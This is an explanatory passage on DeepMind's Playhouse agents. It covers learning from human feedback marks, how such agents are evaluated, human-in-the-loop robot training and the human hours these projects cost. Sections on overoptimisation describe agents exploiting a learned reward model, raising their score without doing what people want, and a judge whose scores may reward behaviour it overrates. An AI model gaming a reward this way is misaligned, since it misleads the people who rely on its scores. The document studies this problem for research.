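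Judging afterwards takes extra people, but it makes the timing of feedback more precise. A Playhouse rater could rewind and click on the moment when the duck fell. In the card game CerealBar, the person giving instructions also pressed buttons to approve or disapprove while the agent was moving, so Suhr and Artzi had to work out which action each press referred to. They assumed a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and matched each press to what the agent had been doing that much earlier. This left 37% of actions without feedback. When they let an unrated action inherit the verdict on a later one, up to eight actions ahead, that share fell to 18%, and about 7% of the resulting labels were wrong. Even so, they found that this feedback taught the agent roughly as much as human demonstrations did.

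### Why raters did not compare episodes

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, such as a person's choice between two answers a language model gave to the same question. This works because the answers differ in quality while the question stays the same.

Sessions in the Playhouse are hard to compare because their houses, requests and conversations differ. One agent might fetch the right duck but drop it in the hallway, while another answers two questions out of three. Which agent did better would depend partly on which setter asked for harder things.

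DeepMind chose not to restart the same episode and have the agent try again, for two reasons. First, it wanted a method that would also suit robots, whose surroundings are harder to reset. Second, the setter responds to what the agent does. If the agent picks up the duck on one attempt and asks a question on the other, the two sessions have little in common after a few minutes.

The team instead compared two moments in the same episode. The later moment counted as better than the earlier one if a rater had placed a positive mark between them, and as worse if the mark was negative. Both moments shared the same house and setter, and usually the same request.

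### Turning marks into a score

The reward model is a network that takes in everything the solver has seen and read up to time *t* and produces a single number, the utility *U*ₜ. It should rise when the solver makes progress and fall when it makes a mistake. DeepMind called its method the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers moment 2 to moment 1 is σ(*U*₂ − *U*₁), where

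σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

This is ½ when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as *U*₂ pulls ahead. For each pair of moments, with moment 2 the later one, the loss depends on the marks that raters placed between them:

| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(*U*₂ − *U*₁) |
| Only negative | −ln σ(*U*₁ − *U*₂) |
| None | *C*(*U*₂ − *U*₁)² |
| Both kinds | The pair is left out |

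Suppose the network gives a utility of 0.2 just before the solver picks up an object and 1.4 just after. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77. If the rater marked the action as positive, the loss is −ln 0.77, or 0.26, and training changes the network very little. If the rater marked it as negative because the solver had picked up the wrong object, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46. Training then pushes the later utility down and the earlier one up.

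The rule for pairs without marks keeps the utility steady when nothing notable happens, and the constant *C* sets how strictly it does so. Adding the same amount to every utility in an episode would leave all of these losses unchanged, so only changes in utility within an episode are meaningful.

The reward model started with the copying agent's weights, so it could already recognise objects and relate them to words. While training it on the marks, DeepMind continued to train it on two of the agent's earlier tasks, predicting people's actions and matching images with instructions. DeepMind also created artificial failures by replacing an instruction or a reply in a third of the episodes with one from another recording, so that a solver might appear to fetch a duck after being asked for a chair.

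In one test, a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit. The model's score rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and again when it put the fruit down, and fell when the agent grabbed a red one. The researchers also replaced an agent's correct answer to a question with various wrong ones. The model penalised all of them, but penalised plausible mistakes less than nonsense.

DeepMind also tried a more obvious design, a network that predicted at each moment whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. An agent trained with this network did better than one that only copied people, but significantly worse than one trained with the inter-temporal model. This is probably because the exact timing of a click is somewhat arbitrary. One rater might click as the avatar's hand closes on the duck, and another half a second later. The inter-temporal model only has to learn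 that the situation was better after the click than before it.

### Turning the score into a reward

At each step, the agent's reward is the change in utility:

*r*ₜ = *U*ₜ₊₁ − *U*ₜ

When these rewards are added up over an episode, every utility except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

(*U*₁ − *U*₀) + (*U*₂ − *U*₁) + … + (*U*_T − *U*_{T−1}) = *U*_T − *U*₀

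The total reward depends only on the agent's starting and final utility. Suppose that picking up the duck raises the utility from 0.2 to 1.4 and dropping it returns the utility to 0.2. An agent that picks it up, drops it and picks it up again collects 1.2 − 1.2 + 1.2 = 1.2, the same as an agent that picks it up once. The agent can't build up reward by repeating the same progress, as long as the utility returns to its old level each time.

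The agent then practised, mostly on recorded requests through setter replay. Training also continued to reward it for predicting what people had done, which kept its behaviour fairly close to theirs. Keeping its decisions about when to speak close to the copying agent's required an additional penalty.

### What the feedback achieved

DeepMind tested the new agent in live five-minute sessions, in which people gave it about 3.5 instructions each and judged the results. It succeeded 89% of the time. The 2022 paper describes this as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. DeepMind's summary uses the 92% figure. A year earlier, MIA had succeeded just over 70% of the time, although in a separate evaluation.

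The new agent also finished its tasks sooner than one that had only copied people, probably because reinforcement learning favours behaviour that raises the utility quickly.

Feedback helped much more with moving and handling objects than with answering questions. Question answering may have had less room to improve, since even an agent that received no images could answer many of the questions. The developers also weighted the reward five times as heavily when training the agent's movements as when training its speech. This weighting may partly explain the difference, or the developers may have chosen it because speech was harder to improve.

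An agent with 71 million parameters that had learned from feedback outperformed a 165-million-parameter agent that had only copied people, both on the six scripted tasks and on difficult requests that people had made up. Only the smaller agent had learned from the 5.1 million marks, so the two agents differed in their data as well as their training method. Still, adding the marks improved performance more than doubling the size of the network did. DeepMind trained agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters, and those that learned from feedback performed better with each increase in size.

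### Two rounds of tower building

All of these results came from a single round of feedback. To test whether a second round would help, DeepMind ran the whole cycle twice for one skill.

Setters first gave instructions to the copying agent. They received the prompt "Ask the agent to build a tower" and made up the details, such as which objects to use and where to put them. Raters marked the resulting 55,000 episodes, and the developers used these marks to train a new agent, which received tower requests in another 66,000 episodes. The developers then added the marks from those episodes to the old ones, updated the reward model and trained a second agent.

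They tested each version on tower requests that they had kept out of training:

| Builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent that only copied people | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| After two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The first round added 29 percentage points and removed 40% of the failures. The second added only 15 points, but it removed nearly as large a share of the remaining failures, 35%.

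The second agent also beat the average person, which copying alone would be unlikely to achieve. Raters can see that a tower has fallen over even if they aren't good at stacking objects with a mouse.

The experiment can't show why the second round helped, because the new marks both described the improved agent's own mistakes and more than doubled the amount of data. To separate the two effects, DeepMind would have needed a third agent trained on 121,000 episodes that all came from the original copying agent.

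It also covered only one skill. The paper mentions a preliminary experiment on naming objects, and its wording suggests that this went less well. Nobody has shown that the cycle would keep working across the full range of Playhouse requests, where 66,000 new episodes would be spread over dozens of skills.

### Why judgments go out of date

Fresh ratings are likely to matter because the reward model can misjudge behaviour that raters have never seen. Suppose that every agent they have watched either placed a block on the tower or dropped it. When an agent instead wedges a block against the tower's side, the reward model has no ratings of similar behaviour to draw on. If it gives this a high score, reinforcement learning will train the agent to repeat it. Researchers call this overoptimisation, where the agent's reward keeps rising but the agent doesn't get better at what people want.

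This is why the 2022 paper calls such feedback "expensive, dynamic, and *local*". Continuing to copy people helps by keeping the agent close to behaviour that raters have seen, but an agent that improves eventually has to depart from that behaviour.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of feedback with small language models. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could check at any point whether the language model was improving or only exploiting the smaller reward model it trained on. Over four rounds, overoptimisation decreased and true quality rose, but most methods gained little after the third round, and every method they tried left some overoptimisation after the fourth.

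Their results support two of DeepMind's choices. Pooling the judgments from every round worked far better than alternatives such as using only the latest batch, and DeepMind pooled its tower marks. They also found it safest to restart the language model from its original state in each round, because a model that learned bad behavior early often kept it. DeepMind restarted both its tower agent and its reward model from the copying agent's weights. Simulated raters are more consistent than people, so the same benefit may be harder to get with human raters.

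### When progress requires a step back

A rater can easily see that an agent has picked up the right object, but it is much harder to see that an odd-looking move will help two minutes later. For example, an agent that has built a tower with the wrong object at the bottom has to take the tower apart to fix it. A rater who sees the tower coming down will probably give a negative mark, and an agent trained on such marks may leave the mistake in place. DeepMind warned that its method could produce "myopic agents" of this sort.

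The training settings make the problem worse. Each reward counts for 4% less with every step the agent waits for it. If a step corresponds to one of the 3.75 images that MIA's design processes each second, a reward seven seconds away counts for about a third of its full value, and one a minute away counts for practically nothing. The agent can still complete long tasks if every stage earns marks of its own, but it has almost no incentive to accept a loss now for a gain much later.

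Moving a robot back before correcting it can be useful. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained two-armed robots on tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger. When a robot was about to fail, a person took over, moved it back to a familiar position, and then showed it how to complete the step, which ended the episode. Ordinary corrections push the task forward from where the robot got stuck, so it has to learn a new solution for each way of getting stuck. Backing out is easier to learn because the robot can return to any of many earlier positions.

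A robot that can back out of a failed attempt can try again. If each attempt at hooking the collar works 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts succeed 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time. With five hours of data, the robot hung up the shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier project had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but it used a different robot. Hu and colleagues made a more reliable comparison on their own equipment, where their method was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations.

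These robots learned by copying rather than from progress marks, so the study doesn't test DeepMind's method. But a rater following the Playhouse guidelines would have had reason to mark many of the retreats as mistakes.

### Learning while people are still correcting

DeepMind's team recorded its agent's sessions with people, collected the marks and trained the agent later rather than during the sessions. The team considered most reinforcement learning algorithms too unstable to use live and thought they needed too much data. Robotics groups have since made live training work.

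Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had a person watch a robot practise and take over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck. Meanwhile, a separate program kept training the policy and regularly sent the robot a new version. Half of each training batch came from human demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's recent experience. Before practice began, the researchers recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and trained a network to provide the reward by recognising from camera images when the task was complete.

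The robots learned tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling an IKEA shelf. They reached 100% success on every task, compared with an average of 49.7% for policies trained to copy the same amount of human data. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. Fitting a timing belt took six hours, and policies trained only by copying succeeded at it 2% of the time.

People intervened often at first and less as the robot improved. Luo and colleagues advise keeping interventions short, because if a person repeatedly guides the robot to success, the training program overestimates how promising the earlier situations were. Live correction isn't possible for every task. To teach a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers relied on 30 demonstrations instead.

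Each of these policies does one narrow job. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy for eight jobs on 16 robots at once, including restocking shop shelves and brewing tea. All the robots sent their experience to a shared training program and received updated policies as they worked. A four-hour session produced about 60 robot-hours of data, some of it from human interventions. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect. The four long jobs took three to five minutes each and earned partial credit for completed steps:

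| Training method | All eight jobs | Four long jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Copying, plus human corrections | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Reinforcement learning on stored recordings | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| The same, continued live on the robots | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Corrections alone did little for the long jobs, and the score for making tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that people correct the same mistake in different ways, which gives a robot that learns by copying inconsistent examples. Reinforcement learning can also use the robot's failed attempts, which can't be used in copying. Live training brought the largest gain on the long jobs, but it also added 60 hours of data.

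### How much correction robots need

In *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with the robot's own practice but trained the robot between sessions, as DeepMind had. People labeled each attempt as a success or a failure, and a network then learned to estimate how many steps remained until success. The estimate falls when the robot makes progress and rises when it makes a mistake, so it serves the same purpose as DeepMind's utility without anyone having to mark individual moments.

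The developers labelled each action as good or bad according to this estimate and trained the policy with the label as part of its input. They automatically labelled human corrections as good. When the policy was in use, they always set the label to good, so it could learn from poor actions during training without imitating them later.

To learn to assemble cardboard boxes, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 with human interventions in each round. The number of boxes it completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. It then folded and labelled boxes with a success rate of about 90% for each step. With T-shirts and shorts, it made 300 attempts per round without corrections, and its success rate rose above 90% after one round.

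Amin and colleagues found that corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't discover by itself. They are less good for refining details such as speed, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts do it inconsistently. *ROVE* (2026) also treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. It cites an experiment in which a mismatch between the operator's hand and the robot's made the robot jerk at takeover and perform worse afterwards. The Playhouse co-pilots had an easier job because they controlled the avatar with the same keys and mouse as any other player.

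Other projects try to reduce the number of corrections. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a program detects when a robot is not making progress and steers it back to a promising position stored from earlier human interventions. People intervened 57% less often than with the best previous methods, and average success was 8.6% higher. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains a shared policy on the experience of up to 96 robots without further expert demonstrations or corrections of their actions.

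Robots can practise this way because developers choose the jobs in advance. Luo and colleagues could train a network to recognise an inserted memory card, and Amin and colleagues could learn to recognise progress from hundreds of attempts at the same box. A setter in the Playhouse, however, may ask for a row of yellow fruit and then for something no one has requested before. Marks within the episode are much more valuable in the Playhouse, because an outcome label on a single attempt gives little information about which moments mattered.

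## How success with people is measured

DeepMind's best Playhouse agent succeeded 89% of the time, as judged by the people who gave it each instruction. Human players scored only 61% in a different test by the same team, in which raters watched videos of them attempting a fixed set of tower-building requests.

Developers of these agents use five kinds of measure. The hours in the table are estimates from figures in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*:

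| Measure | Human time to test one more agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on recordings kept out of training | None | Gives crucial and trivial actions the same weight |
| Scripted tasks | None, but researchers must write and repair the checks | Cover only what a program can check |
| Ratings of recorded video | Up to 30 hours | The setter cannot react to the agent |
| Live interaction | About 180 hours | Each agent faces different requests |
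| Learned judge | None, once people have labelled enough episodes | Misjudges unfamiliar behaviour |

### Live sessions

Testing agents in live interaction comes closest to measuring what developers want to know, but it is slow. DeepMind ran about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or 183 hours of a setter's time, with an average of 3.5 instructions per episode.

With about 7,700 instructions, the standard error due to chance alone is about half a percentage point. Scores still varied between participants, and between sessions with the same participant, because people chose what to ask for. Participants also gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, which makes those agents look better than they are.

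The agent also has to run fast enough to interact with a person live. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at about half real-time speed, and the largest, with 165 million parameters, was too slow to test live.

### When better prediction gives a worse agent

Prediction loss takes no human time to measure because the computer calculates it during training. DeepMind compared it with live scores across variants of MIA and found a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the two measures put the agents in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Prediction loss was useful for identifying poor agents, but the better ones had almost the same loss as one another, partly because a few decisive actions, such as grabbing the right object, barely affect it.

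The 2020 agents that had practised in the Playroom did better with people than agents trained only to copy humans, even though they were worse at predicting human actions. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* concludes that prediction scores are an unreliable guide to how well agents do what people ask.

A developer relying on prediction loss would also have stopped training MIA too early. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that larger networks did better with people even though their total loss on unseen recordings was about the same. In commercial games, Abi Raad and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between prediction and performance beyond the most basic skills.

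### What scripted tasks miss

Scores on DeepMind's six scripted tasks had a rank correlation of 0.64 with live scores. The tasks test whether an agent can go to an object, lift it, place it near another, name its colour, count objects and say whether something is present.

The checks can reject good answers. An agent might call an object "cyan" or "sky blue" when the program accepts only "blue". When DeepMind corrected its check for counting, scores changed by up to 30%. Another program checked whether the coloured objects that setters mentioned were in the room. People scored only 87%, partly because they used colour names missing from the program's dictionary. It would also have penalised the reasonable question "Is there a train in the room?" if the room had no train.

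Scripted scores are most misleading when an agent has trained on them. The DeepMind agent that did so performed well on these six tasks but poorly on people's own requests. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers presume that it could not cope with the variety of people's requests. The requests came from people trying to challenge an agent, but their difficulty cannot fully explain the poor performance, because an agent trained on human judgments did much better on the same requests.

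### The Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind designed the Standardised Test Suite so that people could still judge agents without interacting with them live. The researchers chose 160 scenarios from a month of recorded interactions between people, none of which were used in training. The scenarios were divided equally among 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions, and each category included easy and hard examples.

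To test an agent, the software re-creates the house and replays the recording up to a chosen moment, such as just after the setter has given an instruction. The agent receives the images and words during the replay, then controls the avatar for a fixed time. The software runs each scenario 10 times, producing 1,600 short videos in total, called continuations. Raters watch them and mark the first moment of success or failure.

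In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. A rater marks this as a failure, but a researcher watching the video can see that the agent interpreted "touch" and "yellow candle" correctly but combined them incorrectly.

The suite takes less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing does, which suggests at most about 30 hours per agent, or 70 seconds per continuation. Raters save time because they can skip through a video and don't have to think of requests. With 25% fewer people, DeepMind could test 5.5 times as many agents per month.

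Every agent faces the same scenarios, so differences in what people ask for can't affect the ranking. Some randomness remains because an agent may succeed in one continuation and fail in the next. If the continuations are independent, the standard error from this source is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600) = 0.0125

or 1.25 percentage points. This does not include the effect of choosing these 160 scenarios, since a different set might be easier or harder.

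The suite's rank correlation with live scores was 0.81, the highest of the three measures DeepMind tested. The reported significance levels imply that DeepMind compared only about 20 agents, so part of the suite's lead over scripted tasks may be due to chance.

A serious gap in the suite, however, is that nobody plays the setter after the agent takes control, so the setter's avatar stands still. As with setter replay, the agent cannot get an answer to a clarifying question or hand the setter anything.

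Scores may also rise unevenly. An agent could go from 40% to 60% by mastering the easier scenarios and then stall because the remaining ones are much harder.

### How far raters agree

In 2020, agreement among raters was 88% for human solvers and 92% for human setters. The solver figure is limited evidence that the ratings were reliable, because human solvers succeeded in over 90% of episodes, and a rater who approved every episode would probably have matched the majority about as often.

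Balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, is a better measure. DeepMind mixed reference episodes with known answers in with the others, and raters for the Standardised Test Suite scored close to 90% on these reference episodes.

Even this level of error reduces the differences between agents. Suppose raters reject 10% of real successes and accept 10% of real failures. An agent with a true success rate *s* then receives a score of

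0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.1 + 0.8*s*

A perfect agent scores 90%, and a true difference of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 8.

### Why people score below 100%

These 160 scenarios are the ones on which the average person scored about 73%. To find out why, DeepMind reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures:

| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player did not attempt the task | 25 |
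| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the avatar | 2 |
| The rater was too strict | 15 |
| The answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure | 11 |

Strict raters sometimes rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides. Ambiguous cases included disagreements about shades of pink and about how many objects were in a room when some were hard to see.

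If all 41 cases in the last three rows had counted as successes, the average human score would have been about 84%. The review covered only failures, so it cannot show how many bad attempts raters accepted.

An agent that scores 73% therefore matches an average that includes people who did nothing, which is a low bar.

### Measuring success in commercial games

The game engine reported the positions of objects in the Playhouse, but commercial games rarely give researchers this information. Many do display a message when a player collects wood or completes a quest. For the first SIMA agent, Abi Raad and colleagues detected these messages with software that reads on-screen text, mostly in *Valheim* and the space exploration game *No Man's Sky*.

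For other tasks, human judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours rated videos of the agent, typically with five judges per video. They had to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

The researchers also had to make sure that the agent was following the instruction. An agent that sees a knife, a carrot and a cutting board can guess what to do without reading the instruction. They therefore aimed to test several instructions from the same starting point, and trained an agent that received no language. On one set of *No Man's Sky* tasks, the agent without language succeeded 11% of the time, the SIMA agent 34% and experienced players 60%.

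The judges did not know that some of the videos showed people. Some players seem to have failed because of unnecessary actions, such as opening the starship menu before recharging a mining beam. A setter in a live Playhouse session might have overlooked such an action.

*SIMA 2* introduced a larger and stricter set of tests. In many tasks, the text that signals success now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, so an agent that opens the right menu by chance and closes it again fails. Some tasks limit how many actions the agent can take after finishing. Others require it to complete every instruction in a series. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete a series of three 51% of the time if the steps were independent.

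The first SIMA agent scored lower on the new tests than on the old ones. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and experienced players often missed them because of inattention, system delays or fiddly controls. The researchers therefore published human scores with and without the limits.

### Scores from learned judges

DeepMind's 2020 judge was much better at estimating an agent's average success rate than at judging single episodes.

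For some SIMA 2 experiments, Gemini scored each recording from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted Gemini's instructions until its scores matched human preferences in a small dataset of paired recordings. A score of 50 or more counts as a success, so an average score of 60 does not mean that the agent succeeded 60% of the time.

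SIMA 2 also trained on these scores in some experiments. If the same judge then measures the improvement, part of the gain may come from behaviour that the judge scores too highly. The researchers also instructed the trained agent themselves and recorded how far it got in the game, which is better evidence.

### Which percentages can be compared

The main published scores come from tests with different requests and judges:

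| Agent and score | Requests | Judges | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2020 agent, live: 59% | Live setters | Video raters | Over 90% |
| MIA, 2021: just over 70% | Live setters | The setters | About 93% |
| Feedback agent, 2022: 89% | Live setters | The setters | 96–97% |
| Tower agent, 2022: 72% | Fixed tower scenarios | Video raters | 61% |
| First SIMA agent, *No Man's Sky*: 34% | Fixed tasks | Game experts | 60% |

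Scores are comparable when agents or people took the same test under the same rules. The tower agent can therefore be compared with human builders. The two SIMA agents can be compared on the stricter tests, where SIMA 2's success rate was roughly double the first agent's, but SIMA 2's scores cannot be compared with those originally published for the first agent.

The rise from just over 70% to 89% in the Playhouse probably reflects real progress. Both tests used five-minute sessions in which setters judged the results, and in the same evaluation the 2022 agent also beat an agent that had only learned to copy people. The size of the gain is less certain because setters may have made different requests in 2022. The 2020 score is harder to compare with either because the 2020 agents worked in a single room and were judged by separate raters.

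Dividing an agent's score by the human score can still be misleading. The 2022 agent reached 92% or 93% of the human success rate, but it failed 11% of requests, while people failed only 3% or 4%. The tower agent reached 118% of the human rate, largely because the people it was compared with did poorly.

Many of the first SIMA agent's published results are relative to agents trained on a single game. Its average improvement of 67% over those agents is a relative increase, not a gain of 67 percentage points. If a single-game agent succeeded 20% of the time, a 67% improvement would mean a success rate of about 33%.

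## What the projects cost in human hours and what more hours bought

When two players spend an hour together in the Playhouse, they produce one clock hour of recordings and use two person-hours. Some of DeepMind's published totals count clock hours and others count person-hours, so adding or comparing them requires converting them to the same unit.

### Adding up DeepMind's recordings

For the Playroom, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports 610,608 episodes with an average length of 55 seconds:

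610,608 × 55 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 9,300 clock hours

Each episode involved two people, so the recordings took about 18,700 person-hours. At 8,760 hours a year, the recordings last 1.1 years and the players' combined time is 2.1 years. This probably explains why the paper describes about two years of interaction, while DeepMind's blog post of the same name describes "more than a year". The paper's comparison with childhood uses the larger figure.

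The Playhouse dataset has 310,075 five-minute episodes, or about 25,800 clock hours. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives its total play time as 2.94 years, which matches the clock hours. The dataset is 2.8 times as large as the first when both are measured in the same unit. Comparing the reported figures of "two years" and "2.94 years" directly would understate the growth as about half.

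For the 2022 paper *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters marked 364,690 episodes, or about 30,400 clock hours at five minutes each. Some of these hours may not be new, because some episodes were sessions between two people, which DeepMind may have taken from the 2021 dataset. The number of person-hours is also uncertain, because a session with an agent needed one person, or two if a co-pilot was watching.

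| Recordings | Clock hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom, 2020 | 9,300 | 18,700 |
| Playhouse, 2021 | 25,800 | 51,700 |
| Rated episodes, 2022 | Up to 30,400 | Up to 60,800 |
| These three together | Up to 65,600 | Up to 131,100 |
| Whole project | More than 219,000, if DeepMind counted clock time | Not disclosed |

The last row converts DeepMind's figure of more than 25 years of interaction. The three datasets cover at most 7.5 of those years in clock time, or 15 if DeepMind counted each participant's time separately. That leaves at least ten years that its papers do not itemise.

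Some of the gap in clock hours must come from unrated sessions with agents, since the raters saw only a subset of the sessions. Live tests would add about 183 hours per agent, but DeepMind would have had to test more than 800 agents to fill the gap.

The phrase "25 years" also makes the project sound smaller than it was, because those are years of 24-hour days. At 1,800 working hours a year, 219,000 hours is about 120 years of full-time work, or up to twice that if most sessions had two people.

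### Work outside the recordings

The 25 years probably leave out rating, because a rater watching a video isn't interacting with anyone. The episodes marked in 2022 had an average of 1.2 raters each, for a total of about 438,000 viewings. If each viewing took as long as the episode, the raters spent about 36,500 hours. They could skip quiet stretches but had to stop to place about 14 marks per episode, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

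Testing took additional time. In 2020, people instructed agents in 27,895 live episodes, which would total about 430 hours if they were as long as the episodes between people. Raters also judged around 10,000 recorded episodes for each agent. DeepMind cut these to 75 seconds or less, so they total at most about 210 hours of video per agent.

DeepMind had evaluated more than 500 agents by the time it published *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. At 30 hours per agent, testing 500 on the Standardised Test Suite would take up to 15,000 hours, while testing them live would take about 92,000. The team's score on the suite rose by 24% as it improved its agents, so the evaluations helped it choose better designs even though they added no training data.

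The players' hours don't include the researchers' own time. The 2020 paper credits 29 people, nine of them with work on the virtual environment. If all 29 had worked on the project full time for only six months, or about 900 hours each, they would have spent about 26,000 hours on it, more than the players did.

DeepMind has not published how long it trained participants before recording them, what it paid them, or how many hours of play it recorded for the SIMA agents.

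### What the hours may have cost

OpenAI has published more about its costs. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reports paying contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft. The table below uses that rate, along with $10 and $40, to illustrate what DeepMind might have paid its participants. These are not DeepMind's actual rates.

| Work | Person-hours | At $10 an hour | At $20 | At $40 |
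|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom recordings | 18,700 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million |
| Playhouse recordings | 51,700 | $0.5 million | $1.0 million | $2.1 million |
| Rating in 2022, at viewing speed | 36,500 | $0.4 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Whole project, one person per session | 219,000 | $2.2 million | $4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| Whole project, two people per session | 438,000 | $4.4 million | $8.8 million | $17.5 million |

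The live sessions would therefore have cost about $2 million to $18 million in pay, not counting the raters, the staff and the computers.

Projects also pay for recordings they never use. Baker and colleagues used about 4,500 hours of play for their published results, which cost around $90,000. They spent about $160,000 on contractors in total, because some recordings were affected by software bugs and others were made for ideas they dropped. If DeepMind discarded a similar share, its cost per usable hour was well above the hourly wage.

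At $20 an hour per person, one Playroom request cost about 61 cents because it occupied two people for 55 seconds. A Playhouse request cost about 84 cents. Playhouse sessions had about four requests in five minutes, and solvers spent about half of that time carrying them out. During the other half, the setter was mostly exploring the house, thinking of a request or typing it.

### What each doubling of the data bought

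DeepMind trained two of its 2020 agents on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and half of the Playroom training data, as well as on all of it. Each time the data doubled, the agents' scores on the scripted tasks rose by roughly the same amount. If *N* is the number of hours, then

score ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *N*

where *b* is the gain from one doubling. An equal gain costs twice as much each time:

| Increase in training data | Extra clock hours | Extra pay at $20 an hour |
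|---|---|---|
| From a sixteenth to an eighth | 520 | $21,000 |
| From an eighth to a quarter | 1,050 | $42,000 |
| From a quarter to half | 2,100 | $84,000 |
| From half to all | 4,200 | $168,000 |
| From all to twice as much (not tried) | 8,400 | $336,000 |

The researchers took this trend as evidence that more data alone could close much of the gap between agents and people. The number of hours needed depends heavily on *b*. The best agent succeeded in 59% of its live episodes, 31 points short of 90%. As an illustration, if each doubling added 10 points to that score, reaching 90% would take 3.1 doublings, or about 72,000 clock hours in total. If each doubling added 5 points, it would take 6.2 doublings, or about 620,000 hours.

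The trend is also uncertain because it covers four doublings and comes from scripted tasks, where results match people's judgments only loosely. No success rate can keep rising in a straight line as it nears 100%.

Extra hours of data also raised scores on scripted instructions faster for the agent trained with GAIL than for the one trained without it. Hours spent on one kind of request also improved performance on others. DeepMind took the episodes in which setters used the words "put", "position" or "place", and trained agents on an eighth of them. An agent trained on that eighth alone reached 7% of the performance it would have had with all the data, while one also trained on every other kind of request reached 60%.

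In 2021, the team trained networks of four sizes on five amounts of Playhouse data, again from a sixteenth up to the full set. People interacted with the agents and judged them, so the results are better evidence than scripted scores. Success rose with more data and with larger networks, and repeated training runs gave similar results.

Judging by the prediction losses, the network soon began to memorise what solvers had said and which instructions went with which images, but it showed little sign of memorising solvers' movements. This makes sense because a five-minute session contains thousands of moments of movement or waiting but only about four requests and a few short replies. The researchers suspected that they still had too little data. If so, the shortage was probably greater for language than for movement, and sessions with more conversation might have helped more than the same number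 of hours of ordinary sessions.

More human hours were only part of the reason the agents improved after 2020. MIA's better network produced a gain even on the old Playroom recordings, without any new human hours.

### What feedback cost

The feedback stage seems to have used about as much human time as the recordings that agents copied. The rated sessions took at least 30,400 person-hours, and rating them at viewing speed would add 36,500, for a total of about 67,000. The Playhouse recordings took 51,700. Some sessions may be counted in both totals, so the comparison is rough. After the feedback stage, the success rate in live sessions rose from just over 70% to 89%, although DeepMind measured the two rates in separate evaluations.

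The tower experiment shows more clearly how many hours it took to improve a single skill. If sessions lasted the usual five minutes, its 121,000 new episodes took about 10,100 clock hours, more than the entire Playroom dataset, although each session needed only one person. The first round took 4,600 hours and raised the success rate by 29 points, or about 160 hours per point. The second round took 5,500 hours, or about 370 hours per point. These figures exclude the raters' time.

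DeepMind's 2022 prompt list had 25 kinds of instruction and question. Two rounds of feedback on each kind, at the scale of the tower experiment, would take about 252,000 clock hours, or 29 years, which is more than the 25 years DeepMind reported for the whole project. This estimate is probably too high, because an agent that has learned to stack objects should need less practice at putting one thing on top of another. Even so, training an agent this way on every skill people might ask for would take far too many hours, so feedback has to improve many skills at once, as it did in DeepMind's main experiment.

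### How other projects obtained their hours

Several projects have recorded comparable amounts of human behaviour, but most of their recordings don't contain one person responding to another:

| Project | Hours | What the recordings contain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, whole project | More than 219,000 | Live interaction |
| DeepMind, Playhouse | 25,800 | Live interaction |
| He and colleagues, Minecraft server | More than 13,300 | Live interaction and periods of solo play |
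| Orkin's restaurant game | 1,800 | Live interaction |
| *Game-TARS*, 2025 | About 20,000 | Gameplay, partly with players thinking aloud |
| Baker and colleagues, contractors | About 4,500 | Solo play |
| *Lumine*, 2025 | 2,424 | Solo play |
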